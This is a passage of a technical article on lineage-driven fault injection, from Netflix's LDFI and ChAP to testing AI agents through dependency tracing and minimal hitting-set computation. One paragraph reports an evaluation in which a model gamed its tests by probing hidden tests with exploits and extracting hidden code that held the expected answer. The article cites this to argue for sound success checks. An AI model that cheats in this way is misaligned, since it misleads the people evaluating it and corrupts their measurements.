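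In a simplified version of the first call graph, most of the data came from caches, which store results that other services have already computed. One cache, EC_MAP_LT, held the "list of lists of movies" that a customer sees after logging in. LDFI generated the hypothesis that crashing this cache might stop App Boot from working. Later, the classifier placed a customer's request in the App Boot class, and Zuul labelled the request so that the cache would fail.

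The customer saw no error. In the new call graph, six services and caches replaced the EC_MAP_LT cache. The API service had called MAPLOLOMO, which rebuilt the list by calling several other services, including a front end named GPS and one that handles groups. The cache and its replacements were alternative supports for the same part of the reply, but only the cache had been visible in the normal request.

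After this experiment, LDFI would crash EC_MAP_LT again only in combination with a fault in the group that replaced it, such as a fault in the GPS front end.

LDFI covered the 2<sup>100</sup> possible fault sets for the App Boot request in just under 200 experiments. It found 11 critical failures that could stop customers from streaming, several of which needed faults in more than one service.

The comparison with 2<sup>100</sup> overstates the reduction in experiments, because no tester would try every combination. Testing 100 services singly and in pairs would take 5,050 experiments. LDFI used about 25 times fewer and could also propose larger combinations. Testing each service alone would find the single-service bugs, so the strongest evidence for LDFI is the handful of failures that occurred only when more than one service failed.

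The published accounts differ on how many failures the search found. Netflix's post in January 2016 reported five, one of them a combination of faults. Alvaro and Andrus reported six in a London talk that March, and the October paper reported 11. All three accounts give about 200 experiments. The paper doesn't explain the increase, describe the bugs individually or compare the search with random injection on the same request. It also doesn't rule out other fault sets that could break App Boot, because Molly's guarantee depends on repeatable behaviour, which live traffic doesn't provide.

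### The limits that the team reported

Alvaro and colleagues call their results preliminary. The service had been running for only a short time, and it needed good tracing and an injector that could target individual requests. This precision mattered because the experiments used live traffic, and crashing a whole machine could have affected customers outside the test.

Coarse traces remained a problem. When a call graph doesn't show which services contributed to a reply, the solver returns so many candidate fault sets that the team had time to test only some of them. Alvaro and colleagues planned to rank the candidates by likelihood, using data such as how often particular hardware fails. More detailed traces would also have helped by ruling out candidates that could not have affected the outcome.

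Alvaro and colleagues expected the method to be much easier to use where testers can replay interactions in a separate environment, because they would not need the request classes or the classifier. Testers of agents can often do this, for example by giving the agent a test copy of the order database and restoring it before each run. But the team also saw an advantage in using live traffic, because real customers' devices provided a measure of success that invented requests might not have matched.

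LDFI supplied the list of faults and a way to reproduce them with FIT, but engineers still had to confirm the problem, decide what to change, and fix it. InfoQ also lists fault order as future work. Netflix's formula did not represent order because it recorded only whether each component failed.

### What Netflix kept, and what it dropped

Netflix later took a different approach with the Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP), which tests whether failures in non-critical services cause outages. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) introduced ChAP. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a more developed version with a component, Monocle, that generates experiments automatically.

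ChAP kept Zuul's request labels, the tracing data, FIT and the focus on what customers experience. It replaced the request classes and the 75 percent rule with a controlled experiment. In one example, the service that stores where a viewer stopped watching fails for a random 1 percent of users, while another random 1 percent serve as a control group. Each group has its own small copy of the API service. ChAP then compares the groups' video starts, error rates and server health. Because users are assigned at random, nobody has to predict which services a request will use, and a statistical test can detect partial failures that a 75 percent threshold would miss.

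The lineage and the solver are gone. Monocle tests one dependency at a time and chooses the order with a score, which multiplies four numbers:

criticality = type of dependency × share of requests that use it × (1 + retries) × number of linked dependencies

Monocle multiplies the result by a weight for the type of experiment, and makes the score negative if the experiment looks unsafe. The weight is 3 for an outright failure, 2 for added delay, and 1 for enough delay to cause a timeout. Only experiments with positive scores run.

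LDFI broke a service partly to find out whether a fallback existed. Monocle instead treats a dependency with no configured fallback as unsafe to fail and doesn't run the experiment. This protects customers, but it means Monocle mostly checks fallbacks that engineers have already declared. It could not discover fallbacks that nobody had listed, which are the kind that matter most with an agent.

Basiri and colleagues report that these experiments found incorrectly set timeouts and services that were more important to the business than their owners had intended. In one experiment, they added about 900 milliseconds of delay to a call. Waiting calls filled the small pool of workers that handled them, so the system returned the fallback to everyone for a time. The solution was to shorten the timeout.

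They also report that FIT, which the LDFI service relied on too, could inject only one type of error at each point. In one test, the system coped well when a service returned errors. Netflix later had an incident that the test had not covered, in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find them. Similarly, an agent's tool that fails safely in one way may not fail safely in another.

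Even with automation, members of the team had to use expert judgement to check each apparent vulnerability before reporting it, because false alarms would have made the service teams stop trusting them. Hochstein (2018), in *What I have learned doing chaos at Netflix*, likewise said that people still had to interpret the results and that the team's heuristics limited which experiments it could design.

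Basiri and Hochstein also co-wrote the 2016 paper, but the 2019 paper doesn't cite it or explain why the platform left LDFI out. Part of the reason may be that the two people who had driven the project were no longer at Netflix. By 2016 Andrus had moved to Gremlin, a company that sells failure-testing tools, and Alvaro was at a university.

Other companies had built parts of what LDFI needs. Alvaro and Tymon name LinkedIn, Microsoft, Uber and PagerDuty as having built fault-injection systems, and Google, Twitter and Uber as using call-graph tracing, but they report LDFI itself in use only at Netflix. *Chaos Engineering* (Rosenthal and Jones, 2020) still included a chapter on "the experiment selection problem", which argues that engineers should rethink how they divide the work between people and computers. This suggests that choosing faults automatically from traces had not become routine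 in microservice testing by then.

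## Reconstructing what a successful agent run depended on

Netflix could read a request's route from a call graph, but an agent's trace has no such links between tools. The model makes every call itself, so a call graph of the delivery-date run would link the model to the order database, the calendar and the parcel tracker, but it wouldn't link the database to the tracker. Yet the tracker needed the tracking number from the database. To recover that dependency, a tester has to start from the outcome and work backwards through the trace.

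### Deciding which runs succeeded

A lineage explains an outcome, so the tester first needs a sound way to tell whether the outcome occurred. The scoring rule can greatly affect the result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

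METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

In LDFI, a check that accepts cheating also corrupts the search, because every successful run adds a support. Suppose the testers of the delivery-date agent leave a file with the true date where the agent can open it. When the order database fails, the agent copies the date from the file, and a check that tests only the date records a success with {file} as its support. Every later cut must then break the file too, so the solver stops proposing an outage of the order database alone. In real use there is no such file, and that outage might be enough to prevent a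 correct reply.

The check should therefore read the state that the task was supposed to change. For the airline customer, it should look up the reservation and ignore both the agent's message and the tool's confirmation. If the task is to find something out, the check needs the true answer from a source that the injected faults can't reach. For example, if the agent and the check both got a delivery date from the parcel tracker, and the tester made the tracker return a wrong date, the check would accept the agent's wrong answer.

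*ToolSpace* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates training tasks for agents, verifies each task by automatically checking the final state, some intermediate states and the fields that must appear in the results. The checks on the final state and required fields suit LDFI, but the checks on intermediate states do not, because an agent that reaches the goal by a fallback may never pass through the expected states. For the same reason, Molly's conditions left out anything that could legitimately vary.

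### Four kinds of dependency

An agent's lineage graph can contain four kinds of edge:

- **Data.** A later call uses a value from an earlier result, as when the agent passes the tracking number to the parcel tracker.
- **State.** One call changes something outside the agent, and a later call reads or changes the same thing. An agent might write a file and then run a program that opens it, without the file's contents ever passing through the model again.
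- **Retry.** A call fails, and the error leads the agent to try again or try something else. The error explains why the next call happened but contributes nothing to what that call returns.
- **Influence.** Text in the model's context affects a decision although the model copies no value from it. A note that the parcel has left the warehouse may lead the agent to the tracker instead of the warehouse page.

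Dong and colleagues used fixed rules to extract the first three kinds from over 200,000 recorded runs. In the resulting graph, 69% of the edges were data, 25% state and 6% retry. These figures describe links between tools that recurred across many runs, so they may not match the mix in any one run. The retry rule requires the agent to switch tools after the error and then succeed, so it would leave out the delivery-date agent's second call to the same database.

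Influence is the hardest kind of dependency to identify because the model reads its whole context before each action, so any earlier text may have mattered. *CockpitHAT* (2026), a method for tracing failures in multi-agent cockpit systems, detects some of it. Besides references to earlier items and tool outputs, it records a dependency when a step carries out a plan that an earlier step proposed or runs because an earlier step delegated it.

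### What came earlier and what the outcome used

Assuming that each step used every step before it avoids the difficulty, but it produces far more edges than *GRADE* found evidence for. *GRADE* calls this the full-history assumption. A run of n steps then has n(n − 1)/2 edges, which is 406 for the median run of 29 steps on tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents look up and change database records. In the median run of each of its six collections, *GRADE* found evidence in the traces for between 0.1% and 1.8% of the full-history number of edges.

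*ParaAgent* (2026) distinguishes hard dependencies, where one tool requires a value or state that another produces, from soft ones, where the two only tend to run in a certain order. Only hard dependencies belong in a support. In the paper's graph of 50,011 tools, 71% of the 147,503 dependencies were soft. The graph relates tools in a library, not calls in a particular run, but the figure suggests how often a plausible order could be mistaken for a real requirement.

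Even hard dependencies show only what was enough for this run to succeed, since the agent might have found the date in the mailbox if the tracker had failed.

Once the edges are in place, the tester follows them backwards from the outcome and drops every call not reached this way. Programmers use the same operation, called slicing, to find which parts of a program affected a result.

### Matching values across the trace

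The easiest way to find edges is to look for values from earlier results in later arguments. In *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), a program searches the earlier results for every value in a call's arguments. It ignores empty values, values shorter than three characters and uninformative words such as status labels, since these would match by accident. A language model then checks whether the remaining matches make sense.

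The software in *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) adds an edge immediately if a later call contains an exact identifier, filename or web address from an earlier result. Looser evidence, such as shared search terms or column names, produces only candidate edges. A language model may then propose changes to the graph, and the software rejects any that break the order of events or the graph's format. The tester can see whether each edge came from an exact match, a loose one or the model.

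Matching misses an edge when the model transforms a value before using it, for example by adding two prices or turning a date into a day of the week. It also misses decisions that follow from an empty result, which has no value to match. If the same tracking number appears in both the database and an email, a match can't show which copy the model used.

Nobody has published good accuracy figures for this method. Wu and colleagues hand-labeled 234 correct dependencies in ten traces, but have reported only that preliminary results are promising. GRADE notes that no large collection of agent runs has correct labels for this kind of reliance. It also notes that an edge in a trace shows that two steps touched the same data, not that one relied on the other.

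GRADE tested the recovered edges indirectly, by using features of them to predict which runs would fail. It then rewired the edges so that each step relied on the same number of earlier steps, but different ones. On average, the real edges predicted failure no better than the rewired ones. This is weak evidence against the edges, because two of the four features could not change under the rewiring. But it does mean that a good prediction score doesn't prove the edges point to the right steps.

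### Recording data as it moves

Instrumentation logs the movement of data while the agent runs, so the tester has less to infer afterwards. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built on PROV, a widely used standard for describing how data was produced. A developer adds a marker to each tool's code, and the software logs the tool's inputs and outputs. A wrapper around the language model logs every prompt and response, along with the model's name and settings.

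They demonstrated it on a workflow under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for printing metal parts. A physics model predicts the effects of different control settings, and an agent chooses among them for each layer. Its decision about one layer feeds into the next, so an early error can spread through the whole part. The log connects each decision to the prompt, scores and sensor data behind it, so a user can trace a bad decision back to its source. The demonstration shows that the recording works, but it doesn't measure how much of the recorded input the agent's decisions depended on.

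The main weakness of instrumentation for LDFI is that the log records exactly what went into the prompt but not which part the model used. If the prompt contained the tracking number and the calendar's reply, both count as inputs to the next decision. Instrumentation can also miss what a tool reads behind its interface, such as a settings file that no argument mentions. Alvaro and Tymon point to collecting provenance in the operating system as a partial remedy for conventional software. This can capture such reads without changes to the programs, though someone must then work out what the low-level records mean for the application.

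### Asking a model to read the trace

A language model can recognise a paraphrase or an implicit plan that a matching program would miss. ParaAgent built its graph with language models, using three to vote on each pair of tools and a fourth to break ties. But models can agree on a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues also concluded that asking a model to find every dependency in a full trace does not scale, so they use one only for ambiguous cases.

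The best accuracy figures come from the related task of finding the step that made a run fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collects failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. It defines the decisive error in a run as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best score was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On the one hand-designed system, no method found more than 8.77% of the steps.

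The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may do better. The labels are also uncertain. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total judging what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, without rerunning the agents, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. Finding where a tracking number came from is easier than finding a decisive mistake, so these scores probably understate how well a model could recover lineage.

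The correct answers in a later benchmark are more certain because the researchers injected the faults themselves. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentChaosBench, built from five multi-agent systems that write database queries, books, social media posts and web pages, and assess job candidates. The researchers ran each system on five inputs, once with each of ten types of fault and once with no fault, which gave 250 runs with faults and 25 without. They then removed every sign of the injection from the traces and asked five language models to rank the likely faults and name the component at fault.

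The table shows how often the correct fault appeared among a model's top three guesses. Each model saw 25 cases of each fault.

| Injected fault | Cases recognised, out of 25 (lowest and highest model) |
|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 23–25 |
| Call to another agent times out | 6–23 |
| Reply from another agent is about 15 seconds late | 7–13 |
| Tool is about 15 seconds late | 0–11 |
| Agent repeats the same call | 2–12 |
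| Task goes to the wrong agent | 0–10 |
| Call goes to the wrong tool | 0–5 |
| Oversized response fills the model's context | 0–8 |
| Tool returns corrupted content | 0–5 |
| Safety check passes a forbidden request | 0–1 |

The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right fault first in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It named both the fault and its location in 22% of the cases that had a location.

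Explicit errors are easy to find in a trace, but a wrong result in the right format looks like any other result. A comparison run without the fault made some types of fault easier to recognize. For one model, Qwen3-14B, it raised recognition of oversized responses by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35. It did not help with the safety check, and recognition of corrupted content fell by 5 to 15 points.

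Missing evidence doesn't explain all the low scores. The models recognised at most 12 of the 25 cases in which an agent repeated a call three times with the same arguments, although a short program could count the repetitions. The researchers did not test such a program. A tester reconstructing lineage would do well to use ordinary software to find errors, repeated calls and copied values, and a model only for what is left.

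The models' answers were also unstable. DeepSeek-v4-pro changed its first choice in 48% of cases when rerun, even with the setting that normally minimises randomness. If a model annotates the lineage, the graph and the faults proposed from it may change from one reading to the next.

### Changing a result and running the agent again

The most direct way to test an edge is to change one earlier result, restart the agent from that point and see what it does differently. GRADE cites EDGE, a 2026 system that separates edges confirmed by such interventions from edges that appear only in the record.

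Altering a result is a more reliable way to test whether a run depended on it than removing it, because removal can make the agent switch to a fallback. If the tester removes the database's reply, the agent may find the tracking number in the mailbox and still give the customer the right date, even though the original run depended on the database. If the tester instead replaces the tracking number in the reply with a different valid one, and the new number appears in the next call to the tracker, the value came from the database.

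This method can also detect influence that leaves no copied value, but a run with 20 results takes 200 reruns if the tester alters each result and reruns ten times to allow for chance variation. The tester can do fewer reruns by testing only the edges that other methods leave in doubt. Regenerating only the next action, instead of the rest of the run, also reduces the computation, but it won't reveal an effect that appears several steps later.

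### The lineage of the delivery-date run

Suppose the customer's message in the first run of the delivery-date example included the order number. The check passes because the date in the reply matches the true date. The tester then works backwards from that result.

The date in the reply came from the parcel tracker (T) in step 4, although the agent may have reformatted it. The call to T used a tracking number that the order database (O) had returned in step 2, and the call to O used the order number from the customer's message. The walk ends there because the message is an input to the task, which the tester doesn't intend to break.

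| Step | What it returned | Edge to a later step | In the support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First call to O | A timeout | Retry, to step 2 | No |
| 2. Second call to O | The tracking number | Data, to step 4 | Yes |
| 3. Call to the calendar | Nothing useful | None found | No |
| 4. Call to T | The delivery date | Data, to the reply | Yes |

The agent called O again because its first call, in step 1, timed out. If the first call had worked, the agent would have had the tracking number one step sooner. The timed-out call returned no data, so it isn't part of what produced the date, but it still matters as a record of how the agent responded to a timeout.

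It is less certain that the run depended on the calendar call. No value from the calendar's reply appears later, but the reply was in the model's context when it chose to call T, and an unhelpful reply can prompt an agent to look elsewhere. To test this, the tester deletes the calendar call and its reply from the context and has the model choose its next action several times. If the model keeps calling T with the same number, the tester removes the calendar from the list of dependencies.

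That leaves the support {O, T}. A support lists tools, not individual calls, so "O" means that the database answers at some point during the run. Every support also includes the language model, but a model failure would stop any agent, so testers gain little by injecting one. In other tasks the model may also be able to answer from its training, but that is very unlikely to include this parcel's delivery date.

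### What a wrong edge costs

As with Netflix's call graphs, a missing edge can hide a fault worth testing, while a spurious edge only wastes runs. Dong and colleagues' rules, for instance, look for links only between adjacent calls. In the delivery-date run, the calendar call sits between O and T, so those rules would miss that T's tracking number came from O. A tester using them would record the support as {T}. The solver would then propose breaking T, alone or with other tools, but never O alone, even if an outage of O were enough to leave the customer without a date.

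Wrongly including the calendar, by contrast, would cost only the few runs needed to see that the agent gives the right date without it.

A tester who is unsure whether the run depended on a call should keep it in the support. At the extreme, the tester can skip lineage and put every tool in the successful trace into the support, much as Netflix did with the services in its call graphs. If a run used 12 tools and only two mattered, this would waste ten single-fault experiments, or 100 runs if each experiment is run ten times. It would still miss dependencies outside the trace, such as a record that another program wrote before the run began.

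Coarse lineage has worked well enough for conventional software. In *Seeing the forest and the trees*, Ramasubramanian (2022) used traces of calls between services to choose faults for two workflows at the online marketplace eBay, and used end-to-end tests to check for success. The search found six bugs in adding items to a cart. For completing a purchase, it ran out of faults to try after seven experiments and found no bugs. An agent is less repeatable than a checkout service, so a single run that succeeds despite a tool's failure is weaker evidence that the tool did not matter.

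The advice to include doubtful items applies to steps within a support, not to whole supports. Suppose that in another run the agent looks in both the mailbox (B) and the database and finds the same tracking number in each. The duplicate is a good reason to run an experiment with O down, but {B, T} should enter the model as a second support only after the agent has succeeded that way. Until then, nothing shows that the agent would open the mailbox, or trust what it found there, if the database were down. With {B, T} in the model, the solver would propose breaking O only in combination with B or T. If the agent does not turn to the mailbox, the search would miss that an outage of O alone defeats it.

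## Computing the smallest fault sets that cut every known path

The delivery-date run revealed one support, {O, T}, made up of the order database (O) and the parcel tracker (T). Losing either tool breaks the support, so its cuts are obvious. Once an agent has shown four or five routes that share some tools, the tester has to calculate the cuts because they are hard to spot by eye.

### The problem and its formula

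Suppose the tester knows m supports, S<sub>1</sub> to S<sub>m</sub>, each of them a set of things that can fail. A cut is a fault set F that shares at least one member with every support:

F ∩ S<sub>i</sub> ≠ ∅ for every i from 1 to m

This makes F a hitting set. *The minimal hitting set generation problem* (2016) surveys ways to compute minimal hitting sets, which are not always the smallest. For the encrypted file, {key} and {disk 1, disk 2} are both minimal cuts, but only {key} is the smallest.

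The tester gives each possible fault a variable that is true when the fault occurs, then writes a formula, an AND of ORs with one clause per support, as in Molly's broadcast formulas. A minimal cut is a solution that no longer satisfies the formula if any one of its faults is set back to false.

Some tasks require more than one outcome. The customer might ask for the delivery date and a change of delivery address. According to Alvaro, Molly solves a separate formula for each outcome and combines the solutions. A tester can do the same and test the solutions of both formulas, because a fault set that prevents either outcome makes the run fail.

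### The same calculation in safety engineering

Engineers who design aircraft and power plants also use minimal cuts, which they call minimal cut sets. They usually derive them from a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down through AND and OR gates into basic failures.

Barrère and Hankin (2020), in *Fault Tree Analysis*, give the example of a fire protection system that fails if detection or suppression fails. Detection fails only if both sensors fail. Suppression fails if there is no water, if the nozzles are blocked, or if nothing triggers the sprinklers. The sprinklers go untriggered only if both the automatic and remote triggers fail, and the remote trigger fails if its communication channel breaks or an attacker floods it. The tree has five minimal cut sets: {no water}, {blocked nozzles}, {sensor 1, sensor 2}, {automatic trigger, channel} and {automatic trigger, attack}.

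The LDFI formula is also a fault tree. Its top event is "the customer gets no correct date", with an AND gate below it and one OR gate for each support. The main difference is that engineers draw a fault tree from the system's design, whereas LDFI builds one from successful runs and adds an OR gate for each new support. A cut must satisfy every OR gate, so each fallback the agent reveals makes the top event harder to cause.

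### Solving the delivery-date example

The tester allows at most two tools to fail in the same run, and a failed tool stays down throughout. The search takes three runs with faults.

**Breaking the tracker.** The formula from the first run is (O OR T), so the minimal cuts are {O} and {T}. The tester starts with {T}. The agent gets no answer from the tracker, so it takes the dispatch date from the order database and adds three days, the delivery time given in an email it finds in the mailbox (B). The resulting date is right, and the run's support is {O, B}.

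A tracker failure now cuts every known path only if the mailbox fails too, so the minimal cuts are {O} and {T, B}. The tester injects {O}, the smaller cut, which breaks the database. The agent then finds the tracking number in a confirmation email and passes it to the tracker, which gives the support {B, T}.

Any two of O, T and B now make a cut, and no single tool does. The tester injects faults into both O and T. The mailbox still has the tracking number and the delivery time, but not the dispatch date, so the agent cannot work out the answer from it. The agent instead opens the warehouse web page (W), which lists the delivery date under the order number. The new support is {W}.

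| Faults injected | Tools the agent relied on | Clause added | Minimal cuts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | O, T | (O OR T) | {O}, {T} |
| T | O, B | (O OR B) | {O}, {T, B} |
| O | B, T | (B OR T) | {O, T}, {O, B}, {T, B} |
| O, T | W | (W) | {O, T, W}, {O, B, W}, {T, B, W} |

No cut of two faults remains. The last clause requires W to fail, which leaves one fault to break the other three supports, and no tool belongs to all three. The search within the budget therefore ends after three runs with faults. Testing all four single faults and all six pairs would have taken ten runs.

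If the tester raises the budget to three, the solver proposes the three cuts in the last row. It does not propose the fourth group of three tools, {O, T, B}, because that leaves the warehouse page working. If the agent fails under all three cuts, six runs will have settled all 15 non-empty combinations of the four tools. If it succeeds under any of them, it has found a route missing from the model, and the search continues.

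### How a solver lists the cuts

The formula contains no NOT, so breaking everything always satisfies it, and a SAT solver given only the formula could return that useless answer. The tester therefore adds clauses that enforce the fault budget. With four tools and at most two faults, four clauses are enough, one for each group of three tools. For example, the clause (NOT O OR NOT T OR NOT B) requires at least one of those three to keep working. The number of such clauses grows quickly, to about 3.9 million for 100 possible faults and a budget of three, so solvers use more compact ways to express the limit.

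The tester can also rule out particular faults. If the warehouse page belongs to another company and the test must not touch it, adding the clause (NOT W) excludes its failure. That contradicts the clause (W) from the last run, so the formula has no solution and no permitted fault set cuts every known path.

To list all the minimal cuts, the tester asks the solver for a solution and goes through its faults one at a time, removing each one if the remaining faults still hit every support. The result is a minimal cut. The tester then adds a clause that rules out this cut and every larger set containing it. For {O, T}, the clause is (NOT O OR NOT T). The tester repeats the process until the solver finds no more solutions.

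A hitting-set tree can find the same cuts without a SAT solver. *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016) uses a version of this method, devised by Reiter, to find the faulty statements in a collection of logical rules. For the first three supports of the example, the tree starts from {O, T} and has one branch for breaking O and one for breaking T. Breaking O leaves {B, T} intact, so that branch splits into {O, B} and {O, T}. Breaking T leaves {O, B} intact, so that branch splits into {T, O} and {T, B}. {O, T} and {T, O} are the same set, which leaves three minimal cuts. The fault budget limits the depth of the tree.

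Methods that are good at listing every minimal hitting set are not always good at listing only the small ones. Pill and Quaritsch found this problem in an otherwise fast method, and their improvements in *Optimizations for the Boolean Approach to Computing Minimal Hitting Sets* made it up to about 100 times faster. Testers have plenty of ready-made software to choose from. The 2016 survey covers some twenty algorithms, and newer tools include the one in *A Simple and Effective ASP-Based Tool for Enumerating Minimal Hitting Sets* (2025).

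### Why a hard problem causes little trouble here

*Algorithms for Implicit Hitting Set Problems* (Chandrasekaran, Karp and colleagues, 2011) notes that finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard. Every known method that solves all cases has a worst-case running time that grows explosively with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that a method without this limit exists. The first three supports of the example help illustrate why. If tools are drawn as points and supports as lines, these supports form a triangle, and a cut is a set of points that touches every line. Picking the fewest points is easy for a triangle, but in a large diagram the best choice in one part can depend on choices everywhere else. Listing all the minimal hitting sets is a separate problem, whose difficulty the 2016 survey describes as unknown.

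For an agent with few tools, a computer can check every possible set of faults. Twenty tools have 1,048,576 subsets, which a modern machine can check in a few seconds at most, and a limit of three faults leaves 1,350 nonempty subsets. A large tool library adds little work, because a minimal cut includes only tools that appear in at least one known support. If the agent can choose from 500 tools but its successful runs have relied on 12, the solver has 12 variables to consider.

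Most of the expense is in the runs, which can each take minutes and cost money. The number of runs depends heavily on how precise the supports are. Suppose an agent has two routes with no tools in common, and each route actually depends on two tools. There are four minimal cuts, each with two faults. If the tester instead puts all 12 tools from each trace into its support, there are 144 minimal cuts, and the tester may have to work through most of them. Netflix had the same problem with its coarse call graphs.

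Chandrasekaran and colleagues study problems with too many sets to list. Their algorithm proposes a candidate hitting set and passes it to an oracle, a program that either confirms that the candidate hits every set or returns a set it misses. The algorithm adds the missed set to its list and proposes a new candidate. LDFI has the same structure, with the agent's run as the oracle.

If the tester always injects a smallest cut of the known supports, the first cut that defeats the agent is a smallest fault set that can do so, because any fault set that defeats the agent must cut all the known supports. This guarantee requires an oracle that is always correct, which a single run of an agent does not provide.

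Chandrasekaran and colleagues treat the exact solver as the slow step, so their algorithm collects missed sets with faster guesses before calling it. For agents, a run takes longer than solving the formula, so the tester should solve it again after every run. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also note that the speed of the search depends heavily on which missed set the oracle returns. If the agent had gone straight to the warehouse page when the tracker failed, the supports would have been {O, T} and {W}. These have no tool in common, so one run would have ruled out every fault in a single tool, whereas the search above needed two runs.

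### From the smallest cut to the most likely one

Larraz and Tinelli analyse formal models of safety-critical systems in *Finding Locally Smallest Cut Sets using Max-SMT*. They give the usual reason for preferring small cuts, which is that in practice a failure that needs fewer faults is more probable. The fire protection system is an exception. Barrère and Hankin assign a probability to each basic failure, and multiplying them gives the probability of each cut:

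| Minimal cut | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1, sensor 2 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Automatic trigger, channel | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 5.30 |
| Automatic trigger, attack | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 | 5.99 |
| Blocked nozzles | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| No water | 0.001 | 6.91 |

Both single-fault cuts come last. A tester who worked through the cuts in order of size would start with the two least likely.

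The weights in the last column let a solver find the most likely cut directly. The method uses MaxSAT, a version of the SAT problem in which a solution must satisfy every hard clause but may violate soft clauses, each of which has a weight. The solver minimizes the total weight of the violated clauses. The supports are the hard clauses, and each possible fault adds a soft clause saying that it does not occur. If every soft clause has weight 1, the solver finds a smallest cut. If the clause for a fault with probability p has weight −log(p), the solver finds the most likely cut, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities. A fault with a probability below 1 always has a positive weight, so the best solution never includes one that it doesn't need.

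The computation is fast enough to be practical. Barrère and Hankin report solving fault trees with thousands of nodes in seconds, although they call the problem NP-complete in *MaxSAT Evaluation 2020*. That collection contains 80 fault trees with known best solutions, which other researchers can use to test their solvers.

Suppose that the delivery-date agent's order database is down in 2% of runs, the tracker in 10%, the mailbox in 1% and the warehouse page in 20%. The three remaining cuts are the same size, but their probabilities are 0.0004 for {O, T, W}, 0.0002 for {T, B, W} and 0.00004 for {O, B, W}. The tester should start with {O, T, W}, which is ten times as likely as {O, B, W}.

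The ranking depends on how accurate the probabilities are. Alvaro and colleagues planned to use hardware failure rates, but a tester of agents can use logs of earlier runs, which show how often each tool failed. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the faults are independent, which is often wrong for tools that run on the same infrastructure.

### What one variable stands for

So far, O has meant that the order database fails for the whole run. A tester could narrow the variable to a single call or widen it to a service that several tools depend on, and the cuts would change.

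Retries show the effect of a narrower variable. Let O<sub>1</sub> mean that the agent's first call to the database fails, and O<sub>2</sub> that the second does. Either call would have been enough if it had worked, so at the level of calls there are two supports, and the formula is:

(O<sub>1</sub> OR T) AND (O<sub>2</sub> OR T)

The minimal cuts are {T} and {O<sub>1</sub>, O<sub>2</sub>}, so the retry counts as a fallback, and it takes two faults to cut off the database. If faults are defined per tool instead of per call, O stands for the failure of every call to the database. Both supports become {O, T}, so the two clauses are identical and the retry disappears from the formula. The minimal cuts are then {O} and {T}.

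Neither version is wrong. A brief network problem may affect one call, and a retry is a good defence against it. An outage that lasts the whole run affects every call, however often the agent tries again. Molly includes both kinds of fault in the same clause. In an example from Alvaro, a support needs a message that node a sends to node c at step 2, so its clause covers the loss of that message and a crash of node a at step 1 or 2. The equivalent formula for the agent is:

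(O OR O<sub>1</sub> OR T) AND (O OR O<sub>2</sub> OR T)

Its minimal cuts are {O}, {T} and {O<sub>1</sub>, O<sub>2</sub>}, so the tester can see what a single outage does and which timeouts would have the same effect.

Variables for single calls need stable names, which are hard to assign with agents. Molly identifies a message by its sender, receiver and step, and its simulation repeats those steps exactly. An agent might check a different order first on the next run, and "the second call to O" would refer to something else. Identifying calls by their arguments helps, for example "the first lookup of this order number". With one variable per call, each timeout also counts against the fault budget, so if an agent will make up to six calls to the database, a budget of two can never defeat it through timeouts alone. Starting with one variable per tool is usually simpler, with variables for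 single calls added when the question is whether the agent retries enough.

A shared backend has the opposite effect and makes a system more fragile than the list of tools suggests. If the two disks that hold the encrypted file are in the same computer, the cut {disk 1, disk 2} shrinks to one fault, the loss of the computer. Now suppose that the order database and the tracker both rely on the company's login service, L. Before the agent showed that it could use the warehouse page, the smallest cuts had two faults, one of them {O, T}. With L in the formula, the first three clauses become:

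(O OR T OR L) AND (O OR B OR L) AND (B OR T OR L)

L alone satisfies all three, so a single fault can replace the two-fault cut {O, T}. Even with the warehouse page in the model, the two faults {L, W} form a cut. The earlier search found no cut of that size because it had no variable for the login service. If the warehouse page uses the same login, L alone defeats every known route.

A shared dependency also changes the weights. If the database and the tracker are each down in a few percent of runs, multiplying the two figures makes a joint failure look very rare. But if most of those outages come from the login service L, both tools usually fail together, and the tester should give L its own probability. A shared backend won't normally appear in an agent's trace, which shows only the tool calls, so the tester has to learn about it from the people who run the tools or from the tools' configuration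 files.

### Different kinds of fault need separate formulas

A variable must also specify how the tool fails. Larraz and Tinelli show why with an aircraft controller that reads three altimeters. Their software found a cut of size one, even though a component called a voter averages the two closest readings, which should make a single faulty altimeter harmless.

Two working altimeters can err in opposite directions, and a faulty third reading can then be closer to one of them than they are to each other. The voter averages the faulty reading with the closer good one, and the result can be wrong by up to twice the error allowed for a single altimeter. The controller's safety margin allowed for only one altimeter's error. When Larraz and Tinelli doubled that allowance, the smallest cut grew to two altimeters.

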